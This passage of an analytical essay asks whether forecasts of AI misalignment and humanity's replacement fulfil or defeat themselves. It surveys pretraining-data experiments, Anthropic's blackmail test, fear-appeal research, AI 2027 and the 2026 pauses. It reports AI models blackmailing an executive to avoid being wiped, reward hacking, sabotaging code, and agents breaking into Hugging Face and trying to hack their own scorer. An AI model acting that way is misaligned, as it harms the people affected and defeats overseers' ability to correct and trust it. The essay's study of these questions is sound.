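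The comparison between ordinary and filtered text is more relevant to forecasts because it concerns material that people actually wrote. Filtering reduced the share of harmful answers from 44.7% to 30.9%. But the filter removed most discussion of AI, including technical articles, so the result does not show that predictions of takeover caused the harmful answers. To test that, researchers would have to remove only those predictions.

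Tice and colleagues also trained each model only once, at a cost of about $35,000. Two models trained on the same text can differ by chance, so gaps of a few percentage points may mean little.

### What later training leaves

Post-training narrowed the gap between the ordinary and filtered models from about 14 percentage points to 4. The gap widened to almost 10 points when the researchers told the models "You are an AI assistant" before asking the questions. That sentence raised the ordinary model's harmful answers from 34.9% to 41.0% but hardly affected the filtered model. One would expect this if the ordinary model had learned a negative picture of AI. However, one would then also expect the sentence to affect the model that had learned about misaligned AI throughout its training, and it had no effect on that model.

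After post-training, that model gave fewer harmful answers than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. If this is right, a forecast of AI misbehaviour could sometimes defeat itself by making the finished system behave better. But when the researchers added the same kind of text late in training, harmful answers remained more common than in the ordinary model. The researchers say they have no clear explanation for these patterns.

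AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario, wrote *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* in reply to people who said the scenario might cause the misalignment it describes. The group accepts that this is possible, but thinks it usually requires an extremely prominent prophecy and little or no post-training to counteract it. It cites an experiment in which a model's tendency to reward hack (get a high score without doing what its developers wanted) fell steeply after every kind of post-training that addressed its behaviour.

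The table partly supports the group's view, since the largest increase in harmful answers came from a concentrated dose of text. But some of that increase remained after post-training. This may be because the post-training was simpler than a commercial developer's, and its safety examples mostly concerned people misusing AI rather than AI seeking power. Nobody has published a comparable experiment on a leading commercial model, and such an experiment would cost far more than $35,000.

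### Claude and the blackmail test

In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models from several companies, including its own Claude Opus 4, sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional scenarios. In one scenario, a model handling a company's email learned that an executive was about to wipe the model and that he was having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the wipe.

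In May 2026 Anthropic said it believed the original source of the behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil" (Euronews, 2026). The technical report, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), is more cautious. It considers whether the company's safety training had accidentally rewarded the behaviour, whether other training had caused it, or whether gaps in the safety training had left the model to fall back on pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues favour the last explanation. Nearly all of the safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, whereas in the test the model could use software tools to act on its own.

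Their evidence that pretraining mattered is indirect. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a related test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, perhaps because it was less attached to the character that safety training had given it. Training on fictional stories about well-behaved AI helped, although the stories were not about blackmail. A large set of such stories, combined with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

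Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from science fiction, but they did not trace the blackmail to any particular text. Training on good stories helped, but that does not show that bad stories caused the problem. Training on chats in which Claude advised users on their own ethical dilemmas worked even better, cutting the average rate of bad behaviour over three tests from 22% to about 1%. That result fits a general gap in safety training at least as well as it fits the influence of fictional villains. On 3 October 2026 the news site Silicon Canals corrected an article that had presented science fiction as the proven cause.

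Publishing the blackmail test also made it less useful. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models that had finished pretraining before the test became public. Later Claude models mostly score zero, but Silicon Canals notes that they may have learned from descriptions of the test. A model that recognises the scenario might behave well in the test but badly elsewhere.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four other failures in recent models, including sabotaging code and helping with fraud. Most fictional AI villains don't help people commit fraud, so stories about AI are unlikely to explain every failure.

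### The distance from a bad answer to replacement

To take control of the future, an AI system would have to carry out long plans, escape its developers' control and overcome the people trying to stop it. The models that Tice and colleagues trained could only pick one of two options, and the researchers say their results measure the models' inclinations, not their ability to act on them. The blackmail test involved more capable models, but Kutasov and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that models were not yet capable enough for such tendencies to cause a catastrophe.

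Good answers on these tests would not rule out replacement either, because the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen even if every AI system refused to blackmail anyone.

How much training text matters also depends on why an AI might seek power. According to Qureshi's summary of an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, Evans guesses that sophisticated models mostly act through personas, or characters they have learned to play. If so, stories and forecasts could matter a great deal. But he thinks reward hacking may reflect a separate drive to maximise rewards. Many safety researchers also argue that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. A system that worked this out for itself would resist shutdown even if its training text had never mentioned the idea. Forecasts that it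 would resist would then be correct without being self-fulfilling.

### Filtering, adding and marking text

Developers could filter out text about misaligned AI before training. Tice and colleagues did this with a list of nearly 700 terms, which flagged 9.3% of pretraining documents. They wanted to miss as little as possible, so they accepted that the list would also flag many irrelevant documents, including a podcast transcript that was mostly an advertisement for a course on professional networking. They consider the method too crude for commercial use.

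The filtered model scored only about one percentage point lower on average across seven tests of general ability, but those tests do not measure what a model knows about AI safety. In an online discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, a commenter argued that a model which has never learned about reward hacking may be worse at correcting itself if it happens to discover the behaviour during training. Such a model would also be less useful to researchers who want help detecting deception by other AI systems. The researchers behind the paper replied that they did not expect to recommend filtering out discussion of AI.

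Filtering documents one at a time may also not be enough. Evans warns that models can combine individually harmless examples and infer a whole character from them. The case is stronger for removing a narrower class of text, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model work out when someone is watching.

Adding accounts of well-behaved AI throughout training lowered the rate of harmful answers after post-training by almost 22 percentage points, compared with 4 for filtering. Combining the two brought no clear further benefit. The added documents lowered average performance on the ability tests by 2 to 4 points.

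However, Tice and colleagues based those documents on the test questions. The results on held-back questions make it less likely that the models had merely learned the answers, but those questions had the same two-option format. Kutasov and colleagues found that training directly on situations like the blackmail test improved results on that test but not behaviour elsewhere.

The kind of story also seems to matter. Tice and colleagues had much less success with fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. Kutasov and colleagues succeeded with far less text. They used more capable models, and many of their stories explained why the AI behaved well, but they do not know which features made the difference.

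People who publish warnings could add a standard marker, such as a unique string of characters, so that developers could find the text and leave it out of training data. Developers could also exclude marked warnings from most models but include them when training one for safety research. Adding the marker takes almost no effort, but it works only if developers look for it, and it is lost when a journalist paraphrases the warning or somebody quotes it on social media.

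Authors could instead stop publishing warnings, but this might achieve little. Filtering had only a small effect after post-training, and a single essay is a tiny fraction of what the filter removed. Silence would also keep the warning from people, and an honest forecaster has to weigh that against any effect on AI systems.

### Is it a self-fulfilling prophecy?

Merton's prophecies come true because people believe them, but self-fulfilling misalignment can occur without anyone believing the forecast. The text does not have to be a forecast either, since a film script might shape a model's picture of AI as much as a sincere prediction does.

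The model itself could be the one that believes the forecast, like a boy who hears so often that he is a troublemaker that he becomes one. Harel left open the possibility that advanced AI systems could react to beliefs. But a base model can continue a story about a murderous AI or a kind one, which suggests that it has learned how different characters behave, not that it believes something about itself. A model with a stable character after post-training is a better candidate for having such beliefs, but Kutasov and colleagues found that even their models gave different answers about what "Claude" thinks and what "you" think.

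Self-fulfilling misalignment is therefore closer to performativity than to Merton's prophecy. It resembles the way stock options changed managers who had never heard of the theory behind them. But as in Merton's account, if an AI system blackmails an engineer, people who predicted such behaviour will say they were right about AI. If the system was imitating a character from its training text, the blackmail would be poor evidence for their argument that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid shutdown.

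## How forecasts of replacement could help prevent it, or backfire

Nineveh's king could order his whole city to heed Jonah's warning. A forecast of replacement has to persuade rival companies and governments, and nobody can give orders to all of them. To defeat itself, the forecast has to meet five conditions:

1. It reaches people who can affect the outcome.
2. They believe it.
3. They think they can do something that would help.
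4. They expect enough others to do their part.
5. They act in time.

A warning can fail at any of these conditions. If each has a 70% chance of holding once the earlier ones do, the warning works about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). If the chance that people expect others to join is 20% and the rest stay at 70%, it works about 5% of the time, and a more frightening forecast will not help much. If people believe a claim that replacement is inevitable, the third condition fails.

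Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worries that politicians are responding to AI too slowly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. The time they have to respond may also be shrinking. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

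### Does frightening people work?

Health researchers have tested frightening messages for decades. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers, with more than 27,000 participants. On average, the messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. They worked better when they included advice on how to avoid the danger, and the researchers found no circumstances in which the messages backfired.

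Other researchers are less confident. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long dispute over fear appeals, which critics say make people defensive and rarely work. *Going with the Grain of Cognition* accepts Tannenbaum's overall result but warns that a message may backfire if people feel unable to follow its advice. In one experiment, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed parents pictures of children with diseases that vaccines prevent, and the pictures strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

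Fear also seems to change what people think more than what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 studies and found larger effects on attitudes than on intentions. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated, and the frightening version of its message made no difference. *Misinformation lingers in memory* adds that fear works better for actions people take once than for those they must repeat. Fear might therefore help more with winning a vote to ratify an AI treaty than with enforcing the treaty for decades.

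Climate change is a closer parallel to replacement than vaccination is, because nobody can prevent it alone. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 ways of encouraging action on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Gloomy messages, which aimed to upset people with alarming facts, increased sharing of information on social media the most, by 12.1%. But none of the 11 approaches made participants do more of a tedious task that got real trees planted, and the gloomy messages made them do less. Sharing a post takes a few seconds, so it is weak evidence that someone will make a sacrifice.

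Giving people something to do is not enough either. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* reports that showing people their own carbon footprint, which environmental agencies often recommend, did not change their behaviour. People may have thought their own emissions were too small to matter.

### Experiments with warnings about AI

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, while others read about its immediate harms, its benefits or nothing. In two experiments, the headlines about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause such a disaster by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale.

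Critics had complained that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of this, and their participants still thought these harms were more likely than extinction. The researchers also asked some participants to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their article focuses on beliefs.

Longer exposure to a forecast can have a larger effect. In March 2026, Harvard University hosted a talk and debate about a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which predicts that superintelligence will kill everyone. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys of 89 attendees. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject,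 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

Those 89 people had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and Soares co-wrote the paper. But *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a similar result for experts. AI experts who were given articles about safety became slightly more concerned, though the change was too small to rule out chance. So warnings seem to persuade newcomers more than the people who build AI, who have more influence over the outcome.

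Campaigners also have to choose which danger to emphasise. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. Existential risk had the least potential to mobilise them in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most. In the summer of 2026, the opinion research firm Engagious ran focus groups in which conservatives and liberals registered their reactions to messages as they heard them. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the argument for safety rules that worked with both groups began with present harms, moved to a recent case of AI agents hacking a company, and ended with catastrophe.

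That order may help because people find a prediction easier to believe after something similar has happened. But a campaign about jobs and children may produce laws that address only those issues. A rule against chatbots that befriend teenagers, for example, would do little to stop an AI system from taking control of a government.

### The letters of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. None of the leading companies stopped. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched his own AI company that year. Hürriyet Daily News' *Is artificial intelligence’s meteoric rise beginning to slow?* reported in 2024 that the major companies, including Musk's, had spent tens of billions of dollars to avoid falling behind.

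In May 2023 leading scientists and the heads of several AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that the subject soon reached the White House and 10 Downing Street. Britain held an international AI safety summit that November and also set up an institute to test advanced models. Politicians could try ChatGPT for themselves by then, so the warnings were not the only reason for their interest.

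Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, the signatories gave companies nothing useful to do with the time. But governments could have used it to write rules, and Amodei says that more time for public deliberation is a good thing.

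In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) calls the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". He writes that people who gave sensational warnings became prominent in 2023 and 2024, used language that sounded religious, and demanded extreme measures without enough evidence. In his view, this led to a backlash, and by 2025 politicians were more interested in AI's opportunities than its risks.

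In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger thezvi calls this account false and says Amodei is using "doomerism" as a slur. Other possible causes of the backlash include the new American administration that took office in January 2025 and technology companies' heavy lobbying against regulation. Nobody has measured how much the tone of the warnings contributed.

### AI 2027 and a book about extinction

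In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-writers published AI 2027, a month-by-month story about a fictional company whose AI systems take over its research. Late in 2027 someone leaks evidence that the newest system is working against its makers, and a committee has to decide whether to keep using it. In one ending the committee continues the race with China, and AI kills nearly everyone. In the other it slows down, and humans keep control, although a small group of them holds enormous power.

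In AI 2027, the writers said they were aiming for accuracy and not recommending either ending. They hoped to start a wide debate about how to steer towards a good future, and they offered prizes for rival scenarios. The story is a pair of conditional forecasts, because its ending depends on a choice. But the date in the title made it easy to remember as a single prediction, and critics could call it wrong when Kokotajlo, one of the writers, moved his own estimate to a later date.

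Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read the scenario. When his interviewer asked whether the United States might have to pause, Vance wondered whether China would pause too, and what would happen to Americans if it did not. He took the warning seriously enough to discuss it, but he did not expect China to join a pause.

The organisation behind AI 2027 has since gone from describing the danger to planning a response. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* lists it among those that have worked out how the United States might slow AI development.

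In September 2025, Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Soares, its president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. The title is a conditional forecast, and in the book they call on governments to agree to stop anyone from building superintelligence. No government has adopted that policy. The survey at Harvard shows that the argument can change the minds of people who come to hear it, but there is no comparable evidence that it changed any company's plans.

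### Security breaches and pauses in 2026

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system scoring them. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations, and Meta and Google later disclosed break-ins of their own, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

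Three decisions to slow down followed.

| Announced in 2026 | Company | What it held back | What led to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Two weeks of training on models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run | The attack on Hugging Face and the growing risks of internal testing |
| September | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Its researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour |
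| November | Anthropic | The start of its next model's pretraining, by at least six weeks | A decision to raise its safety standards, with no particular incident behind it |

People had warned for years that AI systems might act against their developers' wishes, but OpenAI stopped training only after its own agents did so. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes the company's explanation that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow "as models become more capable". Any company that had broken into another would also have legal and commercial reasons to stop and fix its security, whatever it thought about humanity's future.

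In September, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments seek a global agreement. He said he had changed his mind because of the attack on Hugging Face and AI's growing ability to build its own successors, which he feared could grow faster than people's ability to control it.

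The incident persuaded him because of a forecast. He acknowledged that the attack had hurt nobody and done little economic damage, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Someone who had never heard a forecast of AI escaping control might have seen only a badly designed test. Earlier warnings may therefore have helped people interpret the attack, even though they had not led companies to slow down beforehand.

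The effect of any one warning that summer is hard to isolate. An open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared in July, the same month as the attack, and Amodei linked to its website when he used the phrase. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk both endorsed Amodei's proposal, but Altman said OpenAI had already been discussing the idea for weeks, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks people were already receptive because of the hacks and because an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned with a public warning.

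Some people distrusted the source of the warnings. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a race between companies is dangerous and writes that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable". But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and he does not want the industry to regulate itself.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's decision in November to pause is the best candidate for a pause caused by a forecast. Amodei said that no safety or security incident prompted it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also proposed a law with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, which it could not yet do. These were precautions against something he expected, although his September essay had named the attack on Hugging Face as one of the two things that changed his mind.

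By his account, the delay was also a competitive disadvantage, since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Anthropic did not stop its smaller research projects.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that nobody outside Anthropic can check either the original date or the new one. The company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so the delay was probably real. But it kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is not a clean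 measure of what investors thought. Still, it gives no sign that they saw the delay as a serious sacrifice.

### Governments that would not slow down

Alberto reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's call in September with his slogan about winning AI. China's state newspaper Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Both governments had heard the warning, but each treated it as a question of who would lead in AI.

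They did take smaller steps. The White House and leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord that supported independent evaluation, and the United States and China agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents. Neither agreement requires anyone to slow AI development.

The fear that China would overtake the United States in AI if the United States slowed down may be exaggerated. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies tested each new model for an extra six months before releasing it, Chinese companies would wait about six months longer for new models to copy, so the gap might hardly change. Longer tests would not slow research inside American companies, but limits on computing power would. ChinaTalk expects such limits to shrink the American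 lead but probably not eliminate it.

If that estimate is right, American officials could slow down without waiting for China to agree. Part of what stops them would be a mistaken belief about China, which better evidence could correct. More forecasts of catastrophe would not correct it, because an official can accept that AI is dangerous and still think China would build it first.

### How warnings helped to create OpenAI

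Warnings about superintelligence have also persuaded people to build it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* argued that a machine much cleverer than humans could take control of the future. Musk recommended the book and said that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Altman cited it in February 2015, when he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

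Three months later, Altman emailed Musk that he thought humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory, the year before. That December, Altman, Musk and others announced OpenAI as a nonprofit that would develop AI for the benefit of humanity. The email became public years later, when Musk sued OpenAI.

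Altman was alarmed by superintelligence, thought nobody could prevent it, and concluded that a more trustworthy group should build it. Each belief is common in forecasts of replacement. Together they helped create OpenAI, which released ChatGPT in 2022 and set off a much larger AI race.

In February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind get funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. The claim about DeepMind has some support, since its founders met Peter Thiel, one of their first major investors, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute organised.

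The pattern continued when Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic. He writes that his concern about AI's risks led him to do so. He hoped a careful company could set an example and push others to improve, which he calls a "race to the top". He tells new employees to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in them.

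Amodei concedes that this works best for a company in the lead and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks this is a bad trade-off. Anthropic's progress encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety, and thezvi considers even the best current safety practices woefully inadequate.

### Would the field have grown anyway?

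AI was already improving before Altman wrote to Musk. Neural networks had won an important image-recognition contest in 2012, and Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. With so much money at stake, somebody would probably have built powerful chatbots without OpenAI, though perhaps later. Google had developed a chatbot before ChatGPT but kept it from the public, then hurried to release one after ChatGPT succeeded.

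The harm from losing a few years depends on what people would have done with them. If Amodei is right that researchers learned little about dangerous models from early ones, time lost before 2023 mattered less than time lost now. But legislators did not need powerful models to start work, and a faster race left them less time to do it.

Altman's comment about Yudkowsky is weak evidence by itself, because Yudkowsky is a prominent critic of his company and Altman may have been teasing him. Altman's 2015 email is better evidence, because he wrote it in private before the company existed. But the email shows rivalry with Google as well as fear of AI, and rivalry alone might have led an ambitious investor to start an AI company.

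Defenders of the warnings also say that the same fears led people to research how to keep AI under control. Amodei began working on AI's risks in 2016. A former OpenAI safety researcher founded METR, which investigated the attack on Hugging Face and now helps check what companies do. Without such people, governments that decided to slow AI down would have found it harder to tell whether companies were complying.

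Safety research can also speed up AI. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a method for training AI on people's judgements of its answers, partly because they wanted systems to do what people intended. The method later helped OpenAI turn a language model into ChatGPT. Counting safety researchers would therefore overstate how much the warnings reduced the risk. Many AI companies would have existed without the warnings, so counting them would overstate how much the warnings increased the risk.

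### When a warning restrains and when it recruits

A voter who fears AI can support a law against it, but a billionaire or leading researcher who fears it can also start an AI company, and may think that this would make the world safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of replacement is 40% if a careless company builds superintelligence first and 20% if a careful one does. A careful newcomer with an even chance of beating the careless company would appear to lower the risk from 40% to 30%. But if the extra competition makes both companies hurry and adds 15 percentage points to the risk whoever wins, the total is 45%, which is higher than the 40% risk without the newcomer.

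In general, the newcomer lowers the risk only if

r < s × g

where r is the risk that the extra competition adds, s is the newcomer's chance of winning, and g is how much safer the newcomer is than the rival. Here s × g is 10 percentage points. If the newcomer's example also makes the rival more careful, as Amodei hopes, r will be smaller. Founders are likely to overestimate g, because few people start a company thinking that they will run it as carelessly as their competitors.

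A warning is most likely to lead people who can build AI to do so if it convinces them that superintelligence is coming whatever they do and that the outcome depends on who builds it. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives them no such reason, because it predicts the same outcome whoever builds it. But people can believe part of a forecast. A founder who accepts that superintelligence would be powerful and dangerous, but not that it would kill everyone whoever built it, still has a reason to build it first.

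The security breaches of 2026 made that reasoning harder to sustain. OpenAI could no longer assume that its own systems would stay within their limits, and Amodei urged every leading company to act as if the attack on Hugging Face had happened to it. A company can assume that a forecast about careless developers describes its rivals, but a breach by its own agents is direct evidence about itself. Relying on such evidence is risky because the agents in these breaches were too weak to do lasting damage, and more capable ones might leave nobody able to respond.

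## Forecasts by people who can affect the outcome

When the head of an AI company says that AI will overtake humanity, part of the forecast is about the company itself. This can happen only if somebody builds such AI, and the speaker runs one of the few organisations that might. A listener needs to know how much of the forecast describes what the company plans to do.

### Predicting and intending

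In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe compared "I am going to be sick" with "I am going to take a walk". The two sentences have the same grammar, but people justify them differently. Someone who expects to be sick has evidence, such as nausea. Someone who is going for a walk has decided to, and if asked why, will give a reason for walking, such as wanting fresh air.

Anscombe distinguished estimates of the future from expressions of intention. An estimate rests on evidence that something will happen, while an intention rests on reasons for doing it, or on "what it would be good to make happen with a view to an objective", a phrase of hers quoted in Marušić and Schwenkler's *Agency and Evidence*.

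A statement about the future can also give an order or express a decision. In Anscombe's example, a doctor tells a patient, in front of a nurse, that the nurse will take him to the operating theatre. The patient learns what is about to happen, the nurse receives an order, and the doctor expresses a decision. Similarly, when a chief executive publicly forecasts that AI will soon do most research, the company's staff may take it as an instruction.

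Predictions and statements of intention also go wrong in different ways. Anscombe imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him, listing what he buys. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the detective should correct the list. If the shopper's list doesn't match, he has bought the wrong things. An outside analyst who wrongly predicts that a laboratory will build superintelligence by 2030 is like the detective. A laboratory that planned to build it by then and didn't is like the shopper, unless it changed its mind, in which case it has made no mistake.

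### When resolve and evidence disagree

In *Belief and Difficult Action* (2012), the philosopher Berislav Marušić asks what people can honestly say about their own future when the evidence suggests that they will fail. In his example, a smoker decides to quit, knowing that most people who succeed have failed several times before. If she tells her family that she won't smoke again, she seems to be ignoring the evidence. If she says that she has decided to quit but will probably start again, she doesn't seem to have decided.

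Marušić argues that if something is up to us, we should settle whether we will do it by asking whether it is worth doing, and we may then believe that we will do it even against the evidence. He counts something as up to us if the only way we can fail is by ceasing to try. Quitting smoking qualifies, however hard it is, but getting into Yale's law school does not, because an applicant can try as hard as possible and still lose to better candidates. A smoker's doctor, who has no say in whether the smoker quits, should go by the statistics.

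Marušić and Schwenkler illustrate the difference with a marathon that allocates its places by lottery. A runner has an 80% chance of getting a place and, if she gets one, an 80% chance of running the race. A bookmaker would treat the two figures alike, but the runner can't, because she has to wait for the lottery result and then decide whether to run. She should still take the second figure seriously as a measure of how hard running the race will be, and might join a training group because of it.

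Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of replacement is 50% if a certain laboratory carries on and 40% if it stops, since its rivals would continue. An outsider who judges from the usual behavior of such companies that the laboratory is 90% likely to carry on can reasonably put the chance of replacement at 49%. But if the head of the laboratory also announces "49%", she is treating her own decision as a matter of chance. It would be more honest for her to give both figures, say which course she has chosen and, if she is carrying on, explain why she thinks that is worth an extra 10 percentage points of risk.

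She can give the order to stop, even though competition puts the whole industry's behaviour beyond her control and her board might dismiss her for stopping. If she expects to be tempted not to give the order, she can arrange help, as the runner did, for example by letting outside evaluators halt a training run.

Promising to try can be another evasion. In an interview with Richard Marshall, Marušić says that "I promise to try to be faithful to you" rings hollow because nothing could prevent the speaker from being faithful. A company can sensibly promise to try to make superintelligence safe, since the research might fail. But a promise to try not to release a system it knows to be unsafe would be hollow, because nothing could prevent the company from withholding the system.

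Many philosophers reject Marušić's view that we may believe against the evidence, and hold that a person can intend to do something without believing that they will. Anscombe thought a man could be determined not to break under torture and yet be certain that he will. On either view, outsiders should judge a laboratory's promises by the evidence, including what the laboratory did the last time it had to choose.

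### OpenAI's date in 2028

In October 2025 Sam Altman said that OpenAI had set internal goals of an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He added that "we may totally fail at this goal", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had also given these dates, which The Information described as a "very specific prediction". The dates can fairly be called either goals or predictions, because a company that sets itself a date normally thinks it has some chance of meeting it.

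In many forecasts of humanity's replacement, AI systems take over their own improvement. An automated researcher would be a large step towards that, though it would not itself replace humanity. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, answers Anscombe's question "Why?" with both reasons and evidence. The reasons it gives for building such a system are that it could make advanced AI cheaper and help solve the problem of keeping AI aligned with human intentions. As evidence of progress, it reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every workday of human labour, and that between January and July the agents came to succeed at more of the tasks researchers gave them.

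The evidence on whether OpenAI will meet its date is mixed. The company says it reached the intern goal on time, but it defined the goal and measured the results itself. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours still needed someone to intervene. OpenAI also warns that research as a whole probably won't speed up as much as these figures might suggest.

OpenAI has also described the goal in different ways. In an OpenAI post earlier in 2026, Altman and Pachocki wrote that by March 2028 "we may have a significant fraction of our research being done by AI systems", working alongside the company's researchers. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* presented this as a retreat from full automation, although OpenAI's post still listed building an automated AI researcher as one of the company's three main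 goals. The September post described an automated researcher that works under human supervision, while Fortune (2026) described the goal as a system that could set its own research questions. OpenAI might therefore meet one version of the goal in March 2028 and miss another.

By Marušić's test, Altman's warning that the company might fail was appropriate, because the success of the research is not up to OpenAI. But OpenAI can decide whether to stop if the work becomes too dangerous, and it firmly commits to responding to unacceptable risks, "including by slowing or stopping".

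OpenAI's record gives some support to that promise, since it paused some training after its agents attacked Hugging Face. But a promise to stop work on one dangerous model is much weaker than a promise to slow down, because the work can shift to other models. In the week after OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model in August, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training work the company analysed, and increased use of other models offset about 85% of that drop.

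### Fictions that make themselves real

Some people make forecasts hoping that the forecasts will help bring about what they describe. In the 1990s the British philosopher Nick Land belonged to the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group formed at the University of Warwick that invented the word "hyperstition" for a fiction that makes itself real. Land contrasted this with superstition, which is merely a false belief.

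His example was cyberspace, which the novelist William Gibson made famous in *Neuromancer* (1984). Land thought the idea had helped attract the investment that made cyberspace real. It may have helped a little, but the novel's clearest contribution was the word "cyberspace". Engineers had been connecting computers since the 1960s, and the internet that investors paid for in the 1990s had little in common with the glowing landscape of data that Gibson's hackers fly through.

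A hyperstition differs from Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy because nobody has to believe it at first. Gibson's readers knew they were reading a novel, but it could still give an engineer something to build or an investor something to imagine owning. A hyperstition is therefore more like the plans and models that sociologists call performative.

Land also forecast replacement. "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future", he wrote in the essay *Meltdown* (1994), and elsewhere he described capitalism as an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence that was assembling itself. Taken literally, this would require an effect to come before its cause. A more ordinary reading is that people's expectations of a powerful AI can lead them to build one. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen included Land in a list of "patron saints" of techno-optimism, though that doesn't show that Land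 influenced Andreessen's investments.

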